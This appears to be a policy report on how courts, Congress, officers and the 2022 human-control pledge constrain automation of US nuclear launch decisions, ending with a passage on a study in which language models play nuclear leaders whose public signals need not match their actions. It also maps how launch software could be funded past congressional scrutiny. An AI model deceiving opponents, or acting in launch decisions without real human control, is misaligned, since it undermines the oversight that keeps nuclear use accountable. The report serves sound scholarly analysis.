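In the 1980s Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, went to federal court to challenge a policy close to automated launch, under which missiles would be fired as soon as computers indicated that the country was under nuclear attack. He argued that the policy took away Congress's power to declare war. In the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), his lawyer asked the appeal judges to declare even the capability for such a launch unconstitutional. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the district judge had dismissed the suit because it raised "political issues" that courts are not competent to decide. The appeals court also rejected it, because it found no evidence that the government had officially adopted such a policy and federal courts do not give advisory opinions.

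To get a hearing, a plaintiff today would also have to prove that an arrangement the government keeps secret exists.

He would also need standing, which means a concrete injury of his own. The fear of dying in a nuclear war doesn't qualify, because everybody shares it. Members of Congress also face barriers to suing. The D.C. Circuit (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed a suit by members over Bill Clinton's bombing of Yugoslavia, reasoning that Congress could settle the dispute by voting. The judges acknowledged a "soft spot" in this barrier, a 1939 case in which the Supreme Court let a group of Kansas legislators sue over a vote they believed state officials had wrongly overridden. Senators might try the same argument if a president ignored their prohibition, but a court could answer that Congress still controlled funding.

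Even a plaintiff with an obvious injury can lose if the case raises a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. Griffith (2010), writing for the full appeals court in Washington, ruled on this ground against the owners of a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant, who had sued for compensation after American missiles destroyed it in 1998. Courts can also dismiss a claim because it comes too early. Lynch (2003), in *John Doe v. George W. Bush*, upheld the dismissal, for that reason, of a suit by soldiers, their parents and members of the House to prevent the invasion of Iraq. In *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan*, the courts likewise held that two congressmen's challenge to cruise missiles in Britain was not ripe.

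Judges have been more willing to act where a statute gave a department a definite task. Colorado and several environmental groups sued over the siting of MX nuclear missiles, and a lower court called the case a political question. In *Romer v. Carlucci*, Heaney (1988) reversed that ruling and held that a defence act's requirement for the Air Force to write an environmental impact statement covered all the MX missiles that Congress had authorised. In *No GWEN Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge* (1988), the Ninth Circuit also allowed people living near radio towers for a nuclear communications network to sue. They lost because the law did not require the Air Force to study the effects of a nuclear war before building the towers.

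Those plaintiffs could show how the project would affect a particular place. Software for sending launch orders has no such local effects, and the government need not admit that it exists. In *Laine v. Weinberger* (1982), a federal court in California declined to examine whether the Navy had to give the public an environmental impact statement for a weapons storage site, because the Navy could neither confirm nor deny keeping nuclear weapons there.

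### Committees, inspectors and officers

Most enforcement therefore falls to Congress. Committee chairs can call officials to testify and, with their committee's backing, compel them to appear. This power passes to Democrats in January 2027. Committees can also withhold part of a programme's money until the Pentagon answers a question. Secrecy limits both powers, because officials give the important answers in closed session and alarmed members cannot explain their concerns to voters or most of their colleagues. For the most sensitive programmes, the law lets the defence secretary inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee.

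Reporting duties make officials put their name to an answer, but the answer may be false. In the 1980s four House Democrats asked a judge to block the test of an anti-satellite weapon, claiming that Ronald Reagan had falsely certified to Congress that he was trying in good faith to negotiate limits on such weapons. The judge refused, calling the matter "a political question that should not be decided in this forum", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Refuses to Block Test of ASAT Weapon*. If Congress finds out that a report is false, it can punish the administration by cutting funding or refusing to confirm nominees.

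The Pentagon's inspector general could help reveal whether a commitment is being kept, because the office can examine classified programmes. The defence secretary may halt an inquiry that touches sensitive operational plans, but must notify Congress. Trump removed the inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. Under the Senate committee's draft, the Pentagon's independent test office would have to check that AI systems work in realistic conditions. The draft would also create a store of data on failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association reported that the administration has proposed cutting the test office's budget by two-thirds.

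Officers must refuse plainly unlawful orders. An order to install software that conflicts with a statement of policy is still lawful, but it would be unlawful if a statute prohibited the software, and an officer who refused it could cite that statute in his defence. He would need to know what the software did, though, and on a secret programme each person may see only a small part of the work.

### A request for launch software

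Suppose the Pentagon wants money for software that would send nuclear launch orders. The president would still choose a strike, and the crews would still turn their keys. Between those steps, the software would confirm the president's identity, write the emergency action message and transmit it, with no officer involved.

| Instrument | Does the software breach it? | Who could act, and when |
|---|---|---|
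| Lima affirmation | No, because the president still decides | Nobody |
| 2022 working paper | Yes, unless sending the order isn't "critical" | Britain and France could object once they learned of it |
| 2022 Posture Review | The same | Pentagon policy officials could object while the request was in draft |
| A directive requiring an officer to send every order | Yes | Reviewers inside the Pentagon could block it before the request reached Congress, unless their superiors changed the directive |
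| Section 1638 | Arguable, since the crews still act | Members could cite it during the budget debate, but would need a majority to stop the money |
| A bar on funds for automated transmission | Yes | Budget officials and lawyers would have to refuse to pay for it, from the day the bar took effect |
| A prohibition on automated transmission | Yes | Anyone ordered to build or install it could refuse, at any stage |
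| A treaty with the same rule | Yes | Other parties could demand an explanation if they found out, and the president could withdraw first |

The first people to learn of the program all work for the president, so a directive has its greatest effect at this stage. The NC3 Enterprise Center would write the requirement, one of the armed services would budget for it, and the Pentagon's budget office and the White House would review it, mostly in the year before Congress sees anything. The commander of Strategic Command could probably stop the program at this point by saying he did not want it.

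The president normally sends his budget to Congress in February, for a fiscal year that begins in October. The program might have its own budget line, or it might be mentioned in one sentence of a classified annex and funded from a large sum for modernising command and control. Staff of the armed services and appropriations committees would have a few months to notice it. If they did, the committees could refuse the money, attach a condition or demand a report.

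The type of provision Congress enacts determines who needs a majority at this stage. With only section 1638 in force, the program goes ahead unless its opponents win a majority against it, probably in secret session and on a bill with thousands of other items. Under a prohibition, the Pentagon would have to propose a change in the law and win a majority for it. A rule like the one for new warheads, which requires a specific request and a separate budget line, would at least ensure that the committees knew what they were funding.

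The Pentagon might avoid the February budget request. It can move modest sums within its accounts without asking Congress, so work could start as an upgrade to an existing message system. A later version might then remove the last officer through a change of settings that cost almost nothing. A bar that applied only to development money would not cover that change, so Congress would do better to forbid operating such a system as well as buying it.

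Once the program is funded, contracting officials, testers and inspectors can each object, if their clearances let them see how the parts fit together. A court is unlikely to help, since no outsider could prove that the program existed. Once the software is running, the officers who used to write and send the launch message are no longer there to question an order. The launch crews could still refuse, but a message sent by the software would look the same to them as one sent by an officer.

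## Whether the pledge survived the change of president in 2025

Donald Trump's administration has repeated the pledge of human control at least four times since he returned to office on 20 January 2025. In October 2025 officials used the full 2022 wording, and by the end of April 2026 they had also published a shorter version. This is a fairly good result, because Trump had no legal duty to keep the pledge and dropped much of Joe Biden's other AI policy at once. But the evidence is a few sentences, mostly in diplomatic documents, and outsiders cannot check whether practice inside the warning centres has changed.

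### The October 2024 framework

The Biden administration turned the pledge into an internal rule three months before leaving office. Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, and the White House published a companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. The framework forbids agencies that run national security systems from using AI in certain ways, including to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

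The framework repeats the wording of the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost unchanged, but as an order that officials had to follow rather than a public statement of policy. It was also narrower than the review because, like section 1638 two months later, it restricted only AI and not older kinds of automation.

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. Three days later he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under that order and to undo whatever conflicted with his own policy. Biden's memorandum stemmed from the revoked order, so the review covered the framework too.

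It is unclear whether the framework is still in force. In June 2026 MeriTalk reported that Senator Adam Schiff's bill would codify several restrictions "already reflected in DOD policy", including bans on removing humans from decisions on nuclear use and on profiling people solely for constitutionally protected activities. Both bans are also in the 2024 framework, so either the framework or departmental rules modelled on it seem to have been in effect in mid-2026, unless the reporter relied on an outdated description of the policy.

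### The full wording returns in October 2025

The Trump administration first restated the pledge during a dispute at the United Nations. In autumn 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved its first resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. The United States voted no. The resolution urges nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans have ultimate control over nuclear use, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

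The United States voted against the resolution, but its explanation of the vote suggests that it still held to the pledge. On 31 October France spoke to the committee on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three governments complain that the resolution neglects the potential benefits of AI. They then reaffirm their "long-standing commitment" to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to" informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. They had used the same formula in their 2022 working paper, and they repeated it nine months after Trump took office.

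The acting American representative to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva restated the national pledge the same month. The Wikipedia article *Nuclear command and control* quotes the official as committing the United States to a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start and end the use of nuclear weapons. The official also said the country stood by its joint commitment with Britain and France.

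The administration objected mainly to UN control of AI. In its *Explanation of vote* on a broader resolution about military AI, the United States promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It had supported a similar resolution in 2024, as Klare notes. The new president changed the American position on who may make rules for military AI, but his diplomats kept the rule on nuclear launch decisions.

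The Pentagon gave a narrower assurance in February 2026, during its dispute with the AI company Anthropic. A senior defence official told the Washington Post that policy still required a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". The official also denied that the department was considering any plan to let AI make that choice, according to *Nuclear command and control*. The quoted wording covers only the choice to use nuclear weapons and leaves out warning, briefing, sending the order and ending the war. An official answering a reporter may not choose words as carefully as a treaty delegation, so the omission is weak evidence of any change.

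### No new posture review

Every president since Bill Clinton had ordered a Nuclear Posture Review, including Trump in his first term. On 3 March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he did not think the department planned another. He called the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). Two days later he told the House Armed Services Committee, "We're actually thinking about a nuclear strategy", but would not discuss details in public.

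Colby was referring to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which seems to contain no counterpart to the 2022 sentence on human control. Its section on nuclear command is mostly about replacing old equipment and protecting the network from attack. It also favours new technology for analysing data and displaying information to the president. A Pentagon official who treated the 2018 review as the governing policy would therefore find support for better briefing software but no explicit rule on keeping people in the briefing process.

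That omission is weak evidence that the first Trump administration wanted automated launches. Few governments addressed the subject in 2018, and the three allies described their 2022 pledge as long-standing policy. Colby's praise concerned when the United States would use nuclear weapons, not whether humans would control the launch. The 2018 review reserved them for "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks".

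Without a new review, the pledge has no obvious place in American policy. The Trump administration has neither replaced the 2022 review nor publicly withdrawn its sentence on human control. In the United States (2026) statement to the NPT Review Conference, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw listed the new National Defense Strategy and National Security Strategy as the country's latest published nuclear policies. He separately mentioned the country's national report to the conference, which contains the administration's fullest written version of the pledge.

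### The 2026 national report

In its national report to the conference, which the Arms Control Association quotes, the administration promises to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" when "informing and executing the President's decisions" to "initiate or terminate" nuclear use.

The report's exact publication date is uncertain. The Arms Control Association places it in May, but it must have appeared by 30 April, because Yeaw told the conference on 1 May that the United States had "recently released" the report and had held a side event about it the day before.

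The quoted sentence omits the phrase "all actions critical to", which appears in the Posture Review and in both of the October 2025 statements. Removing "critical" could strengthen the pledge. A government can no longer exclude a step by calling it routine, so the pledge might cover every act of informing the president.

But removing "all actions" could weaken the pledge. The older wording requires a human in the loop for each critical action. The new wording requires a human for informing and for executing, which someone could read as requiring only one person at each of those two stages. Suppose the Pentagon automated the officers' assessment of a missile warning but kept the commander who briefs the president. To defend this under the 2022 text, it would have to claim that assessing a warning isn't a critical action, but under the 2026 text it could argue that the commander meets the requirement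 for a human at the informing stage.

The other changes matter less. "Initiate or terminate" replaces "initiate and terminate", which makes it slightly clearer that each decision on its own requires human involvement. The administration also kept "in all cases", the firmest phrase in the Posture Review, though both October statements had omitted it.

| Statement | Human role | Stages covered | "All actions critical to"? | Covers ending nuclear use? |
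|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture Review, October 2022 | In the loop, "in all cases" | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Joint explanation of vote, October 2025 | "Control and involvement" | Informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Yes | Only if decisions "concerning" use include it |
| American statement to the UN committee, October 2025 | In the loop | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes | Yes |
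| Defence official, February 2026 | In the loop | The decision whether to use nuclear weapons | No | No |
| National report, by 30 April 2026 | In the loop, "in all cases" | Informing and executing the president's decisions | No | Yes |

The most likely explanation is that somebody shortened a long sentence. Officials had used the full wording twice six months earlier, and nobody has announced a change of policy. But several offices normally review this kind of document, and governments sometimes change nuclear policy by changing a phrase without announcing it. The next joint statement with Britain and France should help show whether the policy has changed. France cited the full 2022 commitment in its own 2026 national report, in a section on control over nuclear weapons, so it does not appear to want to shorten it.

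The conference itself did not strengthen the pledge. Its president announced on 22 May that members could not agree on a final document (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Review conferences normally take place every five years, so the next routine occasion for such a report may come only after Trump has left office.

The administration may also have stopped using the group of five nuclear-armed treaty members to seek the same promise from other nuclear states. Jake Sullivan's 2023 proposal to the group included human control, launch notices and crisis hotlines. The Congressional Research Service's list of measures the Trump administration had proposed to the group by May 2026 includes launch notices and crisis communication but not human control, though the list may be incomplete. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting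 in November shows some continued interest in a shared rule with China, though on military AI in general.

The State Department had meanwhile lost some of the people who handled such promises. In July 2025 it dismissed a number of staff who worked on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and abolished the ambassador-level post whose holder had led American delegations, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Has Been Central to the NPT Since the Beginning*. Three months later, the department's diplomats were still using the pledge's full wording.

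### The nuclear strategy review

By August 2026 the strategy Colby had mentioned in March had become a Nuclear Strategy Review, which he was leading with Admiral Richard Correll, by then head of Strategic Command. The Arms Control Association (2026) says the review is expected to put more emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes. Citing NBC News, it adds that the Pentagon would put less emphasis on being able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used.

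Colby told a conference in Omaha on 5 August that he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options". He and Correll both said that declaratory policy on the conditions for nuclear use would not change. Human control does not come up in this account of the review, so their assurance is not evidence that they reaffirmed the pledge.

The new strategy could still affect the work of the people the pledge covers. Limited strikes have to fit a particular crisis, so planners would probably prepare more of them and revise them more often, which would make planning software more attractive. But a strategy that relied less on hitting enemy missiles before they are launched would reduce the need to act within minutes on intelligence about their movements, which would ease one of the pressures towards automation.

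By law, the Pentagon must send Congress a report on revised guidance for using nuclear weapons before putting the guidance into effect. The Arms Control Association warns that the description of the changes may be muted, but members could ask whether the new guidance repeats the sentence on human control and, if so, which version.

### Directive 3000.09 and the Anthropic dispute

The strongest pressure towards more automation has come from the conventional side of the Pentagon. The Pentagon's main rules on autonomy in weapons are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. In the autumn of 2025, American diplomats at the UN were still citing their country's early policy on autonomous weapons as proof that the United States set the "gold standard" for military AI.

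By May 2026 the Pentagon wanted to change that policy. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee on 19 May that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief. He was answering Senator Joni Ernst, who had asked whether the rules could keep up with a request to raise one autonomous-weapons programme's budget from $225 million to $55 billion. Michael cited the threat from adversaries and the lessons of the war with Iran, and mentioned mine-hunting machines and space-based interceptors that might hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. In June Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days.

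Michael did not propose any change to nuclear launch decisions. A looser directive would not by itself withdraw the pledge, but it could change what the pledge means. The pledge does not define "in the loop", so the Pentagon's 2012 definition for ordinary weapons is the nearest official guide. If the department redefined human control for drones and interceptors, its lawyers might apply the new meaning to nuclear command without changing the nuclear text.

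To fire within 90 seconds, the interceptor must judge almost at once whether a launch is hostile, which raises a second problem. If it sent that judgement to the officers at NORAD and Strategic Command, they would see a program's conclusion before reaching their own. Although the interceptor would not launch nuclear weapons itself, its output could inform a president's decision to launch them.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which led it to designate the company a supply-chain risk, was mainly about surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Nuclear weapons came up in a hypothetical attack on the United States, which the Washington Post mentioned in a February headline. Michael later complained that the company's terms blocked "battlefield management, directing interceptions, developing weapons systems", The Cipher Brief reports. Of these, only interceptions, which are defensive,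 have an obvious connection to nuclear war.

The contract terms could still matter for launch decisions. Michael said that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted contracts allowing "all lawful use cases". Under such terms a company cannot refuse a use that the law permits, and no statute yet plainly forbids an AI system from assessing a nuclear warning or ranking strike options, so the contract would add no limit beyond the Pentagon's own policy. A company that wrote the 2022 formula into its terms would create some outside limit, although the Pentagon could switch to another supplier.

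### How older American policies fared

One change of president is a small sample. Some other US policies that presidents adopted or continued without a binding treaty have lasted through several changes of party.

George H. W. Bush announced in September 1991 that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps a week later. Parts of this policy, known as the presidential nuclear initiatives, are now in doubt. The first Trump administration proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines in 2018. Biden tried to cancel it, but Congress preserved it, and deploying it would reverse part of Bush's decision. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee also wants a new ground-launched missile.

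Congress started the test moratorium with a law that Bush reluctantly signed in October 1992. The law stopped nuclear test explosions for nine months, and Clinton extended the halt as his own policy. Later presidents kept it even though the Senate refused to approve the treaty banning tests. In late October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered new tests. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, then said they would be "system tests" and "not nuclear explosions", according to Inter Press Service, so by his account the moratorium still stands.

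The administration had already weakened its diplomatic support for the halt. In its *Explanation of vote* (2025) of 31 October, the United States opposed a resolution supporting the test-ban treaty, partly because some paragraphs were "undergoing policy review". It was the only country to vote no. That same day it joined Britain and France in reaffirming human control of nuclear use, so the administration had chosen which inherited policies to keep.

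A halt to producing uranium and plutonium for weapons has fared better. The three allies reaffirmed it in the same French statement that contained the human-control pledge, and Yeaw said in May 2026 that the United States had maintained it since the 1990s. The United States gives up little by keeping this promise, since it holds, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America*, 79.8 tons of military plutonium and 361 tons of highly enriched uranium available for weapons.

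The closest parallel to the human-control pledge is the US promise not to use nuclear weapons against countries without them. Jimmy Carter's administration gave the first general version in 1978. Bill Clinton restated it in 1995 with exceptions, and in 2010 Barack Obama limited it to countries that keep their non-proliferation obligations. In 2018 Trump kept Obama's version but reserved the right to adjust it as new threats emerged. Every president kept some version of the promise, but its scope changed between administrations. Countries that want a legally binding version can seek it through regional treaties on nuclear-weapon-free zones, but the United States is party to only one of the five protocols to those treaties.

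The 2018 review's restriction of nuclear use to "extreme circumstances" has changed even less. In August 2024, Biden's diplomats used almost the same words in the U.S. Mission Geneva's *Remarks in Subsidiary Body 4* (2024), after a policy review that had considered promising no first use. Officials evidently carry wording from one administration to the next, even when the presidents disagree about much else.

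Landmine policy has been far less stable. In 2014, Obama barred American forces from using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. Trump cancelled this limit in January 2020 after the Pentagon concluded that it could put troops at a disadvantage, and Biden largely restored it in 2022. War can undermine even a treaty banning these mines. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, criticises Ukraine for "suspending" its obligations under the Mine Ban Treaty, which the treaty does not permit, and notes that other states are withdrawing from it.

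The table counts changes of president up to January 2025, so Trump's two arrivals count separately.

| Policy | First adopted | Changes of president it outlasted | What changed or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurances to non-nuclear states | 1978, Carter | Eight | New exceptions and conditions, notably in 1995, 2010 and 2018 |
| Presidential nuclear initiatives | 1991, George H. W. Bush | Six | Largely intact; a planned submarine missile would reverse part of them |
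| Halt to producing material for weapons | 1992, George H. W. Bush | Six | No change; reaffirmed in 2025 and 2026 |
| Halt to nuclear test explosions | 1992, Congress and George H. W. Bush | Six | In doubt since Trump's order of October 2025 |
| Obama's landmine limits | 2014, Obama | One | Trump cancelled them in 2020 |
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | 2022, Biden | One | Kept; shorter wording in 2026 |

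These cases are not a random sample, and older, forgotten promises may have lapsed unnoticed. But the cases suggest that an informal policy lasts while the armed forces have no strong use for what it forbids. The military did not need more plutonium, but some commanders wanted landmines. Nobody in the American government now publicly wants a machine to decide on a nuclear launch, so the human-control pledge is more likely to last. The part about informing the president is more vulnerable, because commanders want faster warning and planning, and software can supply both.

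### Whether presidents simply want to keep the decision

The pledge may also have lasted because presidents want to keep the launch decision for themselves. The American system is designed on the assumption that they will. According to the Pentagon's nuclear handbook, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2024), the system's parts support the president "in exercising presidential authority over U.S. nuclear weapons operations". A president who values that authority has no reason to hand it to a computer program, whatever his predecessor promised. If this is the whole explanation, presidents would have kept control without the pledge, and its survival in 2025 is no evidence that it restrained anyone.

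The international record offers some support. Leaders of countries with very different political systems have agreed to human control of the decision, and the narrowest statements, such as the one Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima, cover only that commitment. The defence official's assurance of February 2026 fits the same pattern.

Self-interest explains the rest of the American pledge less well. A president would have more power if software carried out every order, because the officers who must send the order and turn the keys can refuse. Yet the Trump administration kept the word "executing" in its national report, along with the reference to ending nuclear use. Habit explains those words better, since diplomats had an approved sentence to copy. That sentence was also useful to them in October 2025, when they wanted to vote against a UN resolution on AI without seeming to favour launches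 by machine.

Presidents have not always insisted on keeping the decision either. Cold War predelegation began in the 1950s, when Dwight Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. The military had also made its own plans. According to *Nuclear command and control*, Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, secretly arranged in 1950 to take control of stored bombs if the country was under attack and he could not reach the president or the air force's alternate headquarters. A president who wants to keep control can therefore still delegate it because he fears being killed before he can retaliate.

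Eisenhower's instructions stayed secret until 1998, and for four decades Americans heard that only the president could order a nuclear attack. A future president could likewise repeat the human-control pledge in public while approving an exception in a classified order.

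## How the commitments would bear on a crisis

The commitments to human control would be tested most in the minutes after a warning of nuclear attack, when a president has very little time to decide. He might let software assess the warning to give himself longer, or he might switch on a system that retaliates without him. The texts treat these two uses of software quite differently.

### How many minutes the president has

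Public estimates usually put the flight time of a long-range missile from Russia to the United States at about 30 minutes, and that of a missile from a submarine near the American coast at 10 to 15 minutes. The president has less time than this to decide, because other people must first detect and assess the launch.

Radar detection takes about ten minutes, and sending a launch order takes perhaps one minute. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied these procedures for decades, estimated that warning crews have about three minutes for a first assessment. No official figures are public for the other steps, so the table uses estimates of one minute for satellites to detect the launch, five to reach and brief the president, and four for the crews to fire the silo-based missiles and for those missiles to get clear.

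| Minutes | Long-range missile, satellite warning only | Long-range missile, with radar confirmation | Submarine missile, satellite warning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Detection | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Assessment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reaching and briefing the president | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sending the order | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Launching and getting clear | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Left for the president | 16 | 7 | 1 |

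The steps overlap, since officers can start calling the president's aides while they are still assessing the warning, and each time allowance could be off by a few minutes. The middle column fits the usual estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes. Waiting for radar to confirm the satellite warning would use up nine of the sixteen minutes he would otherwise have. A submarine-launched missile would leave him about one minute, and if it arrived in ten minutes instead of fifteen, his time would run out before anyone had finished briefing him.

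This deadline applies only to missiles in silos, which an attack could destroy. Submarines at sea could retaliate hours or days later, so a president can wait until the warheads land to decide, as long as he or a successor survives to give the order.

None of the commitments gives the president more time. The Lima affirmation that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons implies that software may not treat a president's failure to answer by the deadline as a decision to launch. The Senate committee's clause would have the same effect. Section 1638 covers the steps after the decision. It provides for people to act in carrying out the order, which takes up some of the last five minutes.

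The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review also keeps officers in the role of assessing warnings, which leaves the president less time to decide. A program might assess a warning in seconds. In the submarine case, when the president has the least time, removing the officers' three minutes would give him four minutes instead of one. The Review forbids that unless the Pentagon claims that assessing a warning isn't a "critical" action. In return, the president gets a human check on what he is told, though the Review doesn't set how long that check must last.

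AI might also give the president more time without removing anyone from the process. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) summarise several scholars' argument that it could make early warning faster and reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. If software made satellite data so reliable that officers no longer waited for radar, the president in the long-range case could have up to sixteen minutes instead of seven. But better analysis of satellite data would not replace the independent check that radar provides.

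### What officers did with earlier false alarms

On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into NORAD's live warning system, and its computers showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

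The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when satellites reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, later recalled that the computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. He judged it false anyway, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and partly because he distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radars did not confirm an attack. The satellites had probably registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket engines.

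Schwartz and Horowitz write that Petrov did not pass the warning up the chain of command, but in other accounts he telephoned his superiors and told them it was false. Soviet leaders might also have waited for radar confirmation, so nobody can know whether he prevented a war, but he spared them from having to decide based on the computer's rating.

These officers' work counts as "informing" a decision, so among the American texts, only the Posture Review and the declarations that repeat its wording would keep a human in the role Petrov held.

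People have also made warnings more dangerous. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the Soviets fed it selective data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggression, and its biased results contributed to a scare in November 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness in response to a NATO nuclear exercise, Able Archer. Humans were in the loop throughout, but they introduced the error and then acted on it.

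In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The crew rejected that output under extreme stress and acted on their own mistaken judgement. Petrov also doubted his system, and his doubt would have looked much the same if the satellite warning had been correct.

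The officers who handled the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 were helped by having a second source and a few minutes to check it against the first. Petrov also had a reason to distrust the warning system. A pledge that only keeps a person present does not guarantee a second source or the time to check it.

### Whether someone who relies on a machine is in control

A president who orders a strike because a program rated an attack as certain has made a decision, but he controlled it only if he could realistically have decided otherwise. If he had no other evidence and no time to ask for any, his control was close to a formality. Experiments can partly test this by measuring how readily people drop their own judgement when it conflicts with a machine's output.

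Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from features such as the wings whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

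Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they got advice. With AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 per cent among those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. This fits the study's theory that people who know a little about AI trust it too much, while novices are warier and experts' trust is better calibrated. Some of the advice was correct, so a changed answer wasn't always a mistake.

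The participants were members of the public, and Horowitz and Kahn suggest studying people who work in national security. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues took a step in that direction by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the picture against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI's advice was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and background in AI. On both measures, wrong advice misled cadets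 less than half as often as the public.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates distrust, because the analysis seems to include cases in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. It counts 516 trials, and one would expect about 524 with AI advice of any kind, given 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions. A cadet who was already right and kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

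They suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study's design cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct when practising against 52 per cent for the public, and the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but it would be less reassuring in a warning centre whose officers had been told that a new program was thoroughly tested, because nobody can test such a program on a real nuclear attack.

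The advice in the experiments was often wrong, which gave people reason to stay alert, but a real nuclear warning system is correct almost all the time. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a program give correct results for ten years may therefore be more likely to believe its first serious mistake than a student who has used it for ten minutes.

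The cadets also faced only one kind of error, accepting wrong advice, so the study could not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no alert. They were students working at a screen with a small course bonus at stake, and their choices cannot show what a tired officer would do when he believes his family may have twenty minutes to live.

An officer may also defer to a machine because the rules require it. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence missiles were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Better training of individuals would not have been enough if the unit's procedures still favoured those settings.

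The difference between the easy and hard rounds matters most for judging a pledge. In the hard rounds, the picture completely hid one identifying feature, so nobody could check the advice by looking. A president who gets a one-minute briefing cannot check the advice either, while an officer with access to the raw radar and satellite data is closer to the position of someone in the easy rounds. If human control over a launch is to mean more than a president's assent, officers must exercise much of it before they brief him. This is the strongest reason to keep "informing" in a commitment.

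### Language models in simulated crises

The experiments with human participants used a simple adviser that identified aircraft. A government might instead ask a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to assess an adversary's intentions or recommend a response. None of the American texts plainly forbids this as long as people stay involved.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a political scientist at King's College London, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a fictional nuclear power. On every turn it assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, issued a public signal and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

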